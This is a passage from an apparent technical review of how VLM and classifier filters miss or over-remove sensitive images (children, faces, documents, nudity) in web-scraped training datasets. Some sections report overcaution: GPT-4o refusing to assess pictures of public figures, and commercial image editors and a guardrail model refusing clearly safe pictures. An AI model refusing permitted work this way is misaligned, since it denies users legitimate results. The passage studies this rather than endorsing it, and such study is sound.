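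With labelled examples, Weng and colleagues could instead choose the best wording and correct its scores. On new examples from the same collection, this worked better than averaging across wordings and needed only one question per image. On the other collection, a corrected average did better than the best single wording for six of the seven models. Thresholds set to flag at most 5% of the safe inputs in the first collection flagged more than 5% on average in the second, with or without the corrections. A curator therefore has to test the prompt and set the threshold on labelled images from the dataset being screened.

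The best threshold also differs between types of content. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail with a separate threshold for each type of risk. One version for text uses thresholds of 87%, 50% and 24% for three types of content involving minors. *GuardPaint* (2026), which describes a safety system for image generators, had no large labelled set for nudity, so it set the threshold by comparing a VLM's scores with human judgements on a small set of difficult pictures. Curators of small datasets could do the same, but difficult pictures alone would not show how often the filter flags ordinary ones.

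All of this requires access to the probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model locally has them, but some commercial services return only text. Baia and colleagues designed their test for text-only access, which they consider more realistic.

### Asking for reasons first

The model could also reason before it answers. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on text, in separate tasks of detecting unsafe content and unsupported claims. Reasoning generally improved accuracy. But when the threshold of a model trained for safety was set so that it flagged only 1% of the harmless texts, the model caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

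Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 or 1, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote out its reasons. No threshold can separate mistakes from correct answers once both have the same extreme scores.

Whether reasoning is suitable depends on how many harmless images the curator is willing to lose. Reasoning did relatively better at higher false positive rates, so it could suit a small benchmark whose curator accepts a rate of 10%. In a collection of a billion images, even a 1% rate means losing about ten million. Chegini and colleagues also averaged the scores with and without reasoning, and in the second task the average did about as well as the better of the two, or outperformed both. Asking the model to state its confidence worked poorly. For one model without reasoning, recall at a 1% false positive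 rate was 30.6% with scores from the probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence.

There is less evidence on images, and it gives little reason for optimism. Samson and colleagues saw no immediate improvement when they asked for reasoning about privacy. *GuardPaint* found that asking for reasoning led Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from 2025, to give contradictory labels. In Kelly and colleagues' test, more reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on visual tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Reasoning can correct a faulty calculation, but it helps less if the model misread the picture. Sun and colleagues' JSON format, which puts the reason before the verdict, is therefore easier to justify as a way to audit a filter than as a way to make it more accurate.

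### Current models

The models in the main privacy test are now two or three years old. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on privacy tasks, but these are no longer current either. Two tests from late 2026 cover current models, but use simple questions unrelated to privacy.

Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and people working alone without tools answered 90.8% of the first questions in each group correctly. A stricter measure requires a model to answer every question in a group correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%,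 down from 91.2% on a single try. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers.

The single-try figures better reflect how a filter works, since it normally asks about each image once. They are probably pessimistic for ordinary pictures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The stricter measure matters when a dataset contains many pictures of the same person, because a stranger may need only one that the filter missed. If a filter has a 98% chance of catching each photo of a child, and its errors are independent, it has only a 72% chance of catching all 16 photos in an album.

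Errors cluster on certain questions. If they were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 attempts right only about 61% of the time, rather than 85.8%. Clustering makes answers more consistent, but it also means that asking the best models again rarely helps. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and had a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four tries. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a much weaker model, the figures were 68.7% and 83.6%.

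In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report what a picture shows or what such a picture would normally show. They took 452 photographs of ordinary objects and removed one essential part from each, such as the handlebar of a bicycle. In October 2026 they asked nine models from that year whether the part was visible. The models were right about only 40% to 70% of the edited pictures, compared with 98% for people, and all nine were wrong about the same 73. They were right about 94% to 99.8% of the unedited photographs.

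For most filters, this bias is the safer one, because a model that reports something absent causes a false alarm. Missing something that is present is more dangerous, and the models did this in 0.2% to 5.8% of the unedited photographs. Those cases were easy, though, because the part was in plain view and the question named it, whereas a question about "private information" leaves the model to work out what to look for.

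When Luo and colleagues told the models, after their first answer, that another detector had not found the part, the models still repeated 44% to 85% of their mistakes. A curator with two detectors should therefore combine their results in code, for instance with a union rule, instead of asking one model to consider the other's result.

Luo and colleagues also ran the test twice. No model's overall score moved by more than four percentage points, but between 5% and 23% of the individual answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. A filter could likewise have almost the same recall in two runs but miss different sensitive images. If a curator reruns such a filter on a later version of a dataset, the program should remove the images flagged in either run, because the second run may miss sensitive images that the first caught.

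## Which sensitive images the filters miss

Running a filter twice and removing every image flagged in either run catches some of the images that a single run misses by chance. It helps much less with images that the filter misses consistently, such as those in which a child has turned away from the camera or a face is only a few pixels wide. Finding out how common such images are requires labeling a collection of ordinary web images, including difficult ones, and counting the sensitive images that each filter misses.

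### A test that includes the difficult children

The best collection for this purpose is the Image-Caption Children in the Wild Dataset (ICCWD), which Kireev, Creţu and colleagues describe in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*. They started from Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a Google collection of web images with cleaned-up captions, and downloaded the 2.27 million images that were still online. A person detector found people, body parts or drawn figures in 951,217 of them, and the researchers randomly selected 10,000 of those. Because they didn't select images by keyword, the dataset includes children whose captions don't mention them.

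Two of the researchers checked all 10,000 pictures for children, meaning anyone who appeared to be under 18. If unsure, they chose the likelier answer. Drawings, statues and cartoon characters counted, as did blurred pictures and partly visible bodies, if the researcher could recognise a child. They found a child in 1,675 pictures and none in 8,262. They could not agree on the other 63 because they judged someone's age differently.

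The researchers report a kappa of about 0.98. Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 63 disagreements in 10,000 pictures, the observed agreement is 99.4%. Two people who each answered "child" for a random 17% of the pictures would agree on about 72% of them, so kappa is (0.994 − 0.717) / (1 − 0.717), or 0.98. The reported figure therefore seems to describe the labels after the two labelers had discussed their disagreements. Some of the earlier disagreements were oversights, such as a child in the background whom one of them hadn't noticed. The final labels are very good, but the kappa is not evidence that one person working alone would find every child.

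Kireev and colleagues left the 63 disputed pictures out of their tests, which excluded some of the teenagers whose ages were hardest to judge. They tried two tools that anyone can pay to use. Amazon Rekognition finds faces and estimates an age range for each. Flagging every picture in which the lower end of any range was under 18 gave a recall of 64.1% and a false positive rate of 5.1%. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, was given only the captions and had a recall of 45.9%. Flagging every picture that either tool flagged raised recall to 75.3% and the false positive rate to 8.2%.

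If the two tools made independent errors, together they would have caught about 81%. They use quite different evidence, but both miss some children, usually because the face is hidden or hard to judge and the caption is about something else. One caption in the set describes only a whale washed up on a beach, although the picture includes a child.

### Prompted models on the same pictures

Neither tool is a VLM. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested more than 20 methods on ICCWD, including several versions of LLaVA, which is a VLM. They also labelled 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a subset of LAION's 2021 collection containing pictures in which software had detected a face, and found a child in 237 of them. They asked LLaVA whether the image contained a child and told it to answer "yes" or "no". In some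 tests they added the caption to the prompt, and in others they also flagged every picture whose caption contained one of 556 words and phrases for children.

The table gives recall / false positive rate in percent. The Rekognition figures use the middle of each age range instead of its lower end.

| Method | ICCWD | LAION-Face sample |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, caption only, explaining its answer | 58.8 / 5.9 | 67.5 / 7.0 |
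| Amazon Rekognition, image only | 61.0 / 2.5 | 86.1 / 7.1 |
| LLaVA-7B, image only | 87.9 / 10.9 | 80.2 / 3.0 |
| LLaVA-7B, image and caption | 89.8 / 13.0 | 85.7 / 3.9 |
| LLaVA-7B, image and caption, plus keywords | 93.9 / 35.0 | 87.3 / 18.1 |

On ICCWD, the general VLM, prompted with a one-line question, found far more children than Rekognition, the commercial face tool. This supports the view that a prompted VLM is a workable filter. Rekognition had the higher recall on the LAION-Face sample, but every picture there contains a face that software can find, so its main weakness, missing children whose faces it can't detect, hardly matters. Which detector misses fewer children therefore depends partly on how many of them are facing the camera.

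Captions and keywords together raised LLaVA's recall on ICCWD by six percentage points. The model found about 100 more pictures of children but also wrongly flagged about 2,000 more pictures.

Creţu and colleagues then used this most sensitive LLaVA filter on the complete collections and estimated what stayed behind. About 42% of the CC3M pictures contain people, 16.9% of those show a child, and the filter misses 6.1% of the children:

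2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800

The true number is probably higher, because this calculation assumes there are no children in the pictures where the person detector found nobody. The same method gives about 519,000 for the 34.3 million pictures of LAION-Face. That estimate is rough because it is based on about 30 missed pictures in the labelled sample. Sampling error in the recall alone gives a range of about 370,000 to 715,000.

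Flagging every image in which either Rekognition or DeepSeek detected a child would have missed fewer. This combination caught 92.4% of the children in the LAION-Face sample, and at that rate it would still miss about 310,000. But it would cost an estimated $23,400 and take an estimated 11,920 days if the calls ran one after another, whereas LLaVA finished in nine days on eight powerful processors.

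How much the missed images matter depends on the reason for filtering. If a curator wants to protect the privacy of the children pictured, each removal protects one more child, so a filter that catches 87% of them largely succeeds. Creţu and colleagues wanted instead to stop people from using an image generator to make abuse images. For that purpose, leaving even a small share of the children's images in the training data can undo much of the filter's protection.

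### Was the 99% test too easy?

Creţu and colleagues suspect that the 99.0% recall of Caetano and colleagues' filter overstates what such models can do. They object that the Instagram test did not count drawings of children as children and used only child pictures whose captions contained keywords such as "family". People who post about a family outing usually point the camera at the child, so a keyword search tends to find large, clear pictures.

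The Instagram test was easier than ICCWD only for recall. With a plain question, the LLaVA models built on Vicuna found about 98% of the children in the Instagram pictures, while a LLaVA model of the same size and type found 90.0% in ICCWD. But Caetano and colleagues had deliberately picked confusing pictures without children, and their models wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of them, compared with 8.0% for the similar model on ICCWD.

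The criticism about drawings is weaker, because Caetano and colleagues wanted to protect real children and had no reason to remove cartoons. A curator with the same aim could reasonably expect recall between the two results, and closer to 90% for images not selected by keyword.

### Why children get past

Neither benchmark breaks down the misses by cause, but Rekognition's results on ICCWD allow a rough division. It found no face in 15.5% of the child pictures and missed 35.9% in total, so failure to find any face accounts for about 43% of its misses. In the rest, it found at least one face but classified every face it found as an adult's, either because it overestimated the child's age or because it found only a parent's face.

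Changing the age threshold can fix a miss only if the tool detected a face in the image. When Kireev and colleagues raised the threshold, recall plateaued at 84.5%, and by then the tool was flagging 72.1% of the pictures without children. LLaVA achieved higher recall with a false positive rate of 10.9%. A VLM can use clothes, body proportions and surroundings, so a hidden face hinders it much less.

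Both kinds of detector can miss small figures. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. In a photo 4,000 pixels wide, a face 100 pixels wide shrinks to about 8 pixels, less than the width of one square. Newer models accept larger pictures, and a curator can also cut a photo into overlapping tiles and ask the model about each one. However, tiling requires more runs of the model, and each extra question adds another chance of a false alarm.

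More detail helps only if the camera recorded it. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) reports a trial of software that looks for children in camera footage by finding faces and estimating ages. The software confirmed a child in only 61 of the 128 segments in which a child was visible and had a detectable face. The best-placed camera captured a face for 35% to 39% of the people it tracked, and the other five cameras did so for less than 2%. Even the best camera recorded children's faces as backlit profiles of 22 to 38 pixels. The developers concluded that moving the cameras would help more than any better model. A dataset curator can't move the cameras, so some children in street scenes and crowds will remain undetectable to software and often to reviewers.

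Teenagers can be hard to identify as minors even when their faces are clear. *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 12 VLMs and 22 specialised models estimated age from 1,100 face pictures. The VLMs were wrong by 5.65 years on average and the specialised models by 9.88. The VLMs mistook between 16% and 29% of the people under 18 for adults. MiVOLO, the most accurate specialised model, did so for 21%, but most of the other specialised models did so for 39% to 100%.

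A purpose-built age estimator is not necessarily safer than a general model. However, the general models still missed about one minor in five, even though every picture showed a face. The published percentages imply that the test contained only about 104 minors. Seed-1.6 missed about 17 of them and Gemini 3 Flash about 20, so the ranking of the better models means little.

A curator who asks the model for a person's age, rather than whether the person is a minor, can at least add a safety margin. Gemini 3 Flash mistook 19.2% of the minors for adults but only 1.4% of the adults for minors. Flagging everyone the model estimates to be under 21, for example, would catch some of the missed teenagers. It would also flag more adults by mistake, but many curators could accept that because there are so few false alarms at the original threshold.

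VLMs can also get an age wrong because they identify the person, rightly or wrongly. Given a photo of the actor Will Smith at 32, Google's Gemma 3 estimated his age at 50, close to his real age when its training data ended. In *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) call this the identity shortcut, because the model uses what it learned about a person instead of judging the face. They found signs of it in newer models too, including Gemma 4 from April 2026.

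Famous people are a small part of most datasets, but the shortcut also affects strangers. Imgrund and colleagues collected pictures from a video platform after the models' training data ended. Qwen 3.5's internal activity resembled its activity for people it recognised in 17.7% of these pictures, and Gemma 4's did in 10.9%. They did not test a child filter, but a filter could mistake a childhood photo of a middle-aged actor for a picture of an adult. The same could happen with a photo of an ordinary child whom the model takes for a celebrity.

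Telling the models to ignore who the person was made no difference. Adjusting their internal activity while they answered reduced the age error by 10.8% on average, though it slightly increased Gemma 4's error on one of the two test sets. The adjustment requires an open model, so curators who use a commercial service can't apply it.

Both studies of age used models from early 2026 or earlier. No one appears to have published a test of the strongest late-2026 models on ICCWD. Those models may well miss fewer small and half-hidden figures, but they would probably miss almost as many teenagers.

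Tools designed for photographed faces make mistakes on drawings. Rekognition missed some of the drawn children in ICCWD because it did not detect their faces. A missed cartoon of a child does not violate anyone's privacy, but it counts as an error if the curator wants to keep all depictions of children out of a training set.

Drawings, like the children seen from behind in Open Images, can look like filter errors even when the output fits the prompt. Adding a definition to the prompt doesn't necessarily bring the model's answers closer to the labels. When Creţu and colleagues defined a child in LLaVA's prompt as anyone under 18, real or fictional, its recall on ICCWD fell from 87.9% to 84.2%, even though the wording was meant to match the labels exactly. Before changing a prompt to improve recall, a curator should therefore look through a sample of the misses and separate the mistakes from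 the disagreements about definition.

### Faces and documents in CommonPool

The most detailed evidence on personal images comes from the audit of DataComp CommonPool by Hong and colleagues. The dataset's curators had filtered it for sexual and toxic content and run a face detector, SCRFD, so that the download software could blur the faces it found. To see what SCRFD had missed, the auditors ran Amazon Rekognition on 100,000 random images. It detected faces in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. The auditors checked these by hand and confirmed that 854 showed real human faces. The rest showed drawings or no face at all.

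That is 0.85% of the pictures, and the basis for their estimate of 100 to 119 million images in the full collection. The estimate leaves out faces that both detectors missed, as well as roughly 1,500 pictures in the sample in which SCRFD found some faces but Rekognition found more. The blurring probably leaves somebody visible in many of those pictures too.

The missed faces were on average smaller and darker than the ones SCRFD found. They also seemed younger, although the auditors warn that Rekognition's age estimates are unreliable. Most covered less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, so it would be hard to identify the person from the face alone. But many of the missed faces were sharp, and an accompanying name makes even a small face easier to identify. Of the 854 pictures, 52 came with a name and 155 with a location. In 48, the face clearly belonged to a child under 13. If the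 sample is typical, the full collection contains about 6 million such pictures of young children with their faces unblurred.

In a separate search, Hong and colleagues found 142 entries that gave somebody's full name together with their religion, race or sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed a face, and SCRFD missed the faces in 20 of them. Blurring the faces in the other 119 would have done little to hide who the people were, because their names still appeared in the caption or in the picture's text.

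Documents stayed in CommonPool because none of its filters checked for them. The auditors found credit cards, passports, driver's licences, US social security numbers and birth certificates, and some of the documents belonged to children. Many were on image-hosting sites, where it's hard to tell whether the owner uploaded them or somebody leaked them.

The often-quoted minimum of 136,000 résumés is a very conservative estimate. In their 0.1% sample, the auditors found 805 legible résumés and cover letters that were not obviously fake, but they based the estimate on only the 168 whose subjects they could match to a real person online. Scaling up from all 805 gives about 800,000 in the full dataset. Even that is probably too low, because they searched mainly for English words. Of the 168 matched documents, 112 gave a physical address, and some listed the writer's disability or their children's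 birth dates.

A VLM that can read text could catch many of these documents, but only if it is prompted to look for them. A VLM prompted to look only for children would miss nearly all of the résumés and credit cards.

Cameras and phones can store personal information inside the image file, including the time, the place and the owner's name. CommonPool's download tool extracts this metadata and keeps it. About 102,000 pictures in the audited sample had a location field, and 28.6% of those that the auditors rechecked contained exact coordinates, which suggests that about 29 million pictures in the full collection do too. Roughly 6% of the pictures with exact coordinates also came with a full name. A VLM can't find this information by looking at the picture, but a curator can delete the metadata from every file without losing any images.

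### Intimate images

Even after years of development, nudity detectors' results still depend heavily on which tool is used. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) tested several on 1,054 pictures from the sexual category of UnsafeBench, 683 of them unsafe. For FalconsAI, a small free classifier, 91% of the pictures it flagged were unsafe, but it missed more than 59% of the unsafe ones.

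The published accuracy and F1 scores imply a recall of about 83% for the guardrail model LlavaGuard and 89% for Google's ShieldGemma 2. ShieldGemma 2 also flagged about 80% of the harmless pictures, which partly explains its high recall. The researchers' own product, KidsNanny, matched ShieldGemma 2's recall with far fewer false alarms. That result deserves some caution because the researchers sell the product and keep most of its design secret.

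Of the unsafe pictures tested, 25 were sexual mainly because of the words in them, such as screenshots and memes. LlavaGuard caught 14 of these, ShieldGemma 2 caught 21, and KidsNanny, which extracts the text and passes it to a language model, caught all 25. With so few pictures the exact rates are uncertain, but LlavaGuard's drop from 83% to 56% on these pictures is large enough to take seriously. A curator who considers private sexual messages intimate should add text recognition to the filter, as the CommonPool auditors did to find documents.

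It is hard to say which general model misses the least nudity. *ReVision* (2026) describes a test of Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL, using the same prompt and the same 800 pictures, which covered nudity, weapons, public figures and other categories. Gemini detected 88.4% overall, GPT-4o 84.5% and Qwen 83.1%. No model was best in every category, and Qwen reported by far the most nudity despite having the lowest overall rate.

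Qwen's score doesn't show that it is the best nudity filter. The pictures came from image generators, and the labels record what each prompt asked for. If a generator drew a clothed person when asked for a naked one, a model that correctly reported no nudity was counted as missing nudity. The score also ignored false positives, which favours a model that flags too much.

A filter also misses sensitive images when it lets through pictures the model refuses to assess. In the test, GPT-4o declined to answer for 41 pictures, 40 of which contained public figures. Its recall for public figures was 78.2% on the pictures it answered for, but 61.5% overall when refusals counted as "not detected". Flagging every refusal instead would have raised overall recall to about 83%.

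## Which harmless images are removed, and what that costs

Lowering a threshold, adding a detector or flagging every refusal catches more sensitive images but also removes more harmless ones. How much this damages the dataset depends on which images are removed, because false alarms are rarely spread evenly.

Some false alarms occur because the model misidentifies what a picture shows. Others occur because the curator never decided whether, for example, a nude painting counts as sensitive. A curator can tell them apart by giving the prompt and the flagged picture to a few people. If they all answer "No", the model made an error. If they disagree, the prompt is too vague, and a better model would not help.

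### Mistakes by the model

Child filters react to things that usually appear near children. Caetano and colleagues' filter flagged a picture of a woman holding two dolls, probably because the model associates dolls with children. The false alarms in crowds may have a simpler cause, since each small face gives the filter another chance to mistake an adult for a child.

Nudity filters also react to things other than nudity. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined three classifiers that developers had used on datasets or generated images, and mapped which parts of a picture raised the score. All three reacted to women's faces and to people eating. The safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion also flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. It compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of 17 undisclosed concepts,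 some of which evidently have embeddings close to those of similarly shaped food. In one picture of a woman beside a much more exposed man, LAION's classifier reacted mainly to the woman's face.

Today's VLMs would probably recognise a doughnut, but current systems still refuse many harmless pictures. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested commercial image editors and found that Gemini accepted only 65.2% of the safe pictures in the sexual category, and GPT 60.4%. GPT also accepted only 65.9% of the safe pictures in the hate category, so sexual content can't explain all of these refusals. Because the paper tested image editors, its results may not carry over to dataset filters.

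Captions can also cause mistakes. The most sensitive filter in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* searched captions for 556 words and phrases, even inside longer words, so "brat" matched "celebration". By the same rule, "son" matches "person" and "lass" matches "glasses". Matching only whole words avoids these errors without changing the VLM.

### Pictures that depend on the definition

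A photo of a mother breastfeeding may show a bare breast, a child and a private moment, so filters for nudity, children or privacy could each remove it, even though some mothers publish such photos deliberately.

*Large image datasets* (2020) reports that an NSFW classifier gave the "bikini" class in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photos, an average score of 0.859 out of 1. Most people would call an ordinary swimwear photo harmless, but this class also contained 24 confirmed pictures taken by beach voyeurs. Exempting swimwear would keep both the catalogue photos and the voyeurs' pictures, because a model often can't detect whether the woman agreed to be photographed.

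NSFW classifiers also flag artistic nudes. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three classifiers on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 143 contemporary works that online platforms had censored. The classifiers flagged 7.4% to 35.8% of the WikiArt nudes and 21.5% to 47.9% of the censored works. The classifier with the fewest false alarms also missed more than a quarter of the pornographic pictures in a separate test, so it was more permissive towards nudity in general rather than better at recognising art.

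Riccio and colleagues count all the flagged artworks as errors because they assume that artistic nudity is safe. That is reasonable for a Renaissance painting of Venus, which raises no privacy concern, but about two thirds of the censored works were photographs or photorealistic drawings. The person in a photograph may have agreed to its exhibition but not to its use in a training set.

How many images count as unsafe depends heavily on the definition. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), people labelled the same images under five written policies, two of them deliberately extreme. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which prohibited even a kiss.

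Writing detailed rules and exceptions into the prompt seems to reduce false alarms. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested recent VLMs on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. When given only short definitions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more random posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%, which suggests most of the flags that disappeared were false alarms.

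With the full policy, the published precision and recall imply that Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless random posts and GPT-5.6 about 3.6%. These rates are only a rough guide for image filters, because the posts included text and the categories included rudeness and threats. None of the models flagged any of the 1,000 posts from verified news organisations, universities, governments and similar accounts. A curator who checked only such professional material would therefore have found no over-blocking.

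Models don't always apply the exceptions they are given. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired 265 images with varying policies, so that nearly every image was acceptable under some and forbidden under others. For instance, a medical policy allows nudity in medical or educational contexts, while a family-safe policy blocks it everywhere. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 74.2% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 67.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 57.3%, compared with 89% for people. The three models scored 50.6, 45.5 and 18.8 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit only for correctly changing the answer when the policy changes.

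Newer models may do better, but extra safety training doesn't guarantee it. Piao and colleagues show a guardrail model blocking a picture of an antique revolver in a museum-like display, even though the policy expressly allowed museum exhibits. Song and colleagues had more success by training a model on pairs of policies that required opposite answers for the same image. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.1 on the measure of changed answers.

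### Whose pictures disappear

The most detailed figures on unequal removal come from tests of the older NSFW classifiers. Leu and colleagues ran them on CC3M pictures that annotators had labeled with people's apparent gender, skin tone and age. They treated all the pictures as safe, so every flag counted as a false alarm. The table gives the percentage of pictures flagged. "Young" means 15 to 29.

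| Classifier | Women / men | Lighter / darker skin | Child / young / adult / senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional image network | 1.2 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.1 | 1.1 / 0.9 / 0.4 / 0.0 |
| LAION's classifier | 18.5 / 0.7 | 8.4 / 1.9 | 1.2 / 12.3 / 3.5 / 0.0 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5 / 4.1 | 5.2 / 1.6 | 9.1 / 6.8 / 4.0 / 5.8 |

On CC3M, LAION's classifier flagged pictures of women 28 times as often as pictures of men. Some of those flags may have been reasonable, since CC3M comes from the open web and includes revealing pictures. But on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the classifier flagged 5.1% of pictures of women and 0.8% of pictures of men. A curator concerned with children's privacy would want to remove many of the flagged pictures of children anyway, because they showed babies in nappies or without clothes.

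The CC3M sample had 1.75 pictures of men for each picture of women. Removing everything that LAION's classifier flagged would raise this to about 2.13.

Filters unrelated to sensitive content can shift a dataset in the same direction. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studied a quality filter that keeps the 30% of DataComp CommonPool whose pictures and captions match best according to CLIP. Among pictures with a single face, those that software classified as male outnumbered those classified as female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The filter also removed more pictures of older women than of older men, more of boys than of girls, and more captions with words such as "gay" or "transgender". Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where an already underrepresented group loses a larger share of its pictures.

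They warn that differences in how websites write captions may be part of the cause. Whatever the cause, successive filters multiply each other's effects on the finished dataset. If LAION's nudity classifier then made the same errors as on CC3M, men would outnumber women in those pictures by about two to one.

There seems to be no comparable audit of a prompted VLM used as a dataset filter, but related tests give reason to expect differences between demographic groups. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) found that when a VLM was asked whether a pictured person had some character trait, the probability it gave to "Yes" varied with gender, race, age and skin tone. For the darkest skin tones, that probability was above average for more than 80% of the negative traits. A filter that removes images when the probability of "Yes" passes a threshold could have similar biases, although questions about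 character are more open to prejudice than questions about nudity.

Age estimates are also uneven. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), the open model Phi placed 57% of the people it was shown between 18 and 29. A curator who used such a model to flag everyone estimated to be under 21, as a safety margin for teenagers, might lose many images of adults.

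Removing a photo doesn't necessarily harm the person in it. A woman whose holiday photo is removed from a scraped dataset has more privacy than a man whose photo stays in. The harm is to people who later use, or are assessed by, a model trained on too few pictures of women.

### What removal does to trained models

Creţu and colleagues trained image generators from scratch on CC3M and LAION-Face, with and without their filter for removing pictures of children. The filter removed 27.2% of CC3M and 26.7% of LAION-Face. About 7% of the pictures in CC3M show children, so roughly three quarters of the pictures removed from it, about 466,000, did not show children.

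They then prompted each generator 50 times with "playground", "woman" and "mother", and people rated the results. They summarise the damage as difficulty in generating playgrounds and young women, but the detailed results are more mixed. Filtering made playgrounds harder to generate for generators trained on LAION-Face, but not for those trained on CC3M. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and a face on a playground is usually a child's, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, which left enough empty playgrounds to learn from.

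The filtered models could still generate women, and in some cases mothers became easier to generate, perhaps because fewer of the remaining pictures of mothers had children in them. But the mothers looked older, and on LAION-Face, women and mothers appeared more often as paintings or in other stylised forms. A standard measure of overall image quality rarely changed significantly, so a developer who checked only that measure could have missed these changes.

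A filter with fewer false alarms solved only part of the problem. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women were no longer more stylised, but on CC3M the new filter led to fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. Some distortion may be unavoidable when children are removed from the data, because they appear together with mothers and playgrounds. With 50 images per prompt and many comparisons, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

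Over-blocking may have affected the main result of the study. Creţu and colleagues measured how hard it was to generate images of a child wearing glasses, which they used as a harmless substitute for abuse images. Their published word list would also have removed pictures with "glasses" in the caption. The filter may have seemed more protective than it was, because the training data contained fewer glasses as well as fewer children.

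A bigger dataset would leave more pictures of playgrounds for the model to learn from, but it would not correct an imbalance. A filter that removes 18.5% of pictures of women and 0.7% of pictures of men changes the ratio of women to men by the same factor in a million pictures as in a billion. Models learn from such proportions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in LAION's 2021 collection by apparent gender and race. A linear model based on what appeared together in the data predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

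### When a lost picture is cheap

Caetano and colleagues put recall first because losing a harmless picture costs little compared with publishing a private one. To weigh the two mistakes, suppose that publishing a sensitive picture is R times as bad as losing a harmless one, and that a picture has probability p of being sensitive. Removing it is then the better choice when

p × R > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 / (1 + R)

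If R is 100, the curator should remove every picture with more than about a 1% chance of being sensitive. R should be higher for an intimate photo than for a number plate, so it makes sense to use different thresholds for them.

For a large web scrape, this argument is strong. LAION-5B would still have more than four billion entries after losing 27% of them, and hardly anyone would miss a particular beach photo. But the formula counts every lost picture as an equally small loss, which is wrong when a filter removes most of the pictures of one subject, as it probably did with the playgrounds in LAION-Face, or when one group bears most of the losses.

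Small benchmarks are more vulnerable, mainly because a filter's false alarms are not random. A benchmark for over-blocking, for example, needs harmless pictures of swimwear and breastfeeding. If the curator screens it with a VLM that wrongly flags such pictures, the benchmark loses many of the images on which VLMs fail, and the models tested on it will look better than they are. The smaller sample size matters less, since losing a random fifth of 1,000 images widens the margin of error by only about 12%.

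The argument is also weak for medical data. A nudity filter would remove many pictures of skin conditions on the breasts or genitals, and a diagnostic model trained on the remaining pictures would probably be worst at recognising those conditions. But the pictures are private, so a curator can't simply exempt them from screening and publish them.

### Alternatives to removal

Blurring faces instead of removing images reduces the damage from false alarms. If a filter mistakes a doll for a child, blurring spoils the doll's face but keeps the rest of the picture. Blurring would also have kept the playground pictures in LAION-Face, though a generator trained on them might learn to draw children with blurred faces. It suits broad privacy filters such as Dinh and Jin's, which flag more pictures than most curators would be willing to lose.

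However, the software first has to find every face or number plate, and CommonPool's face detector missed some faces. Any name in the caption also remains. In intimate photos, blurring the face gives little protection because friends may still recognise a tattoo or a bedroom. Blurring is not an option for CSAM, because curators are not allowed to keep it, even to edit it.

Restricted access keeps the pictures intact but limits who can see them. It is the best fit for medical images. Researchers who want the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR must complete training and sign a data use agreement. Creţu and colleagues went further and withheld the LAION-Face sample that they had labelled for children, to keep it from people with bad intentions, so outsiders can't easily check the labels behind their recall figures. Restricted access also doesn't solve the problem of consent, because the people in scraped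 pictures never agreed to let approved researchers see them.

LAION originally left filtering to users. This keeps the curator from removing harmless images, but anyone can also use the published NSFW scores to find nude images.

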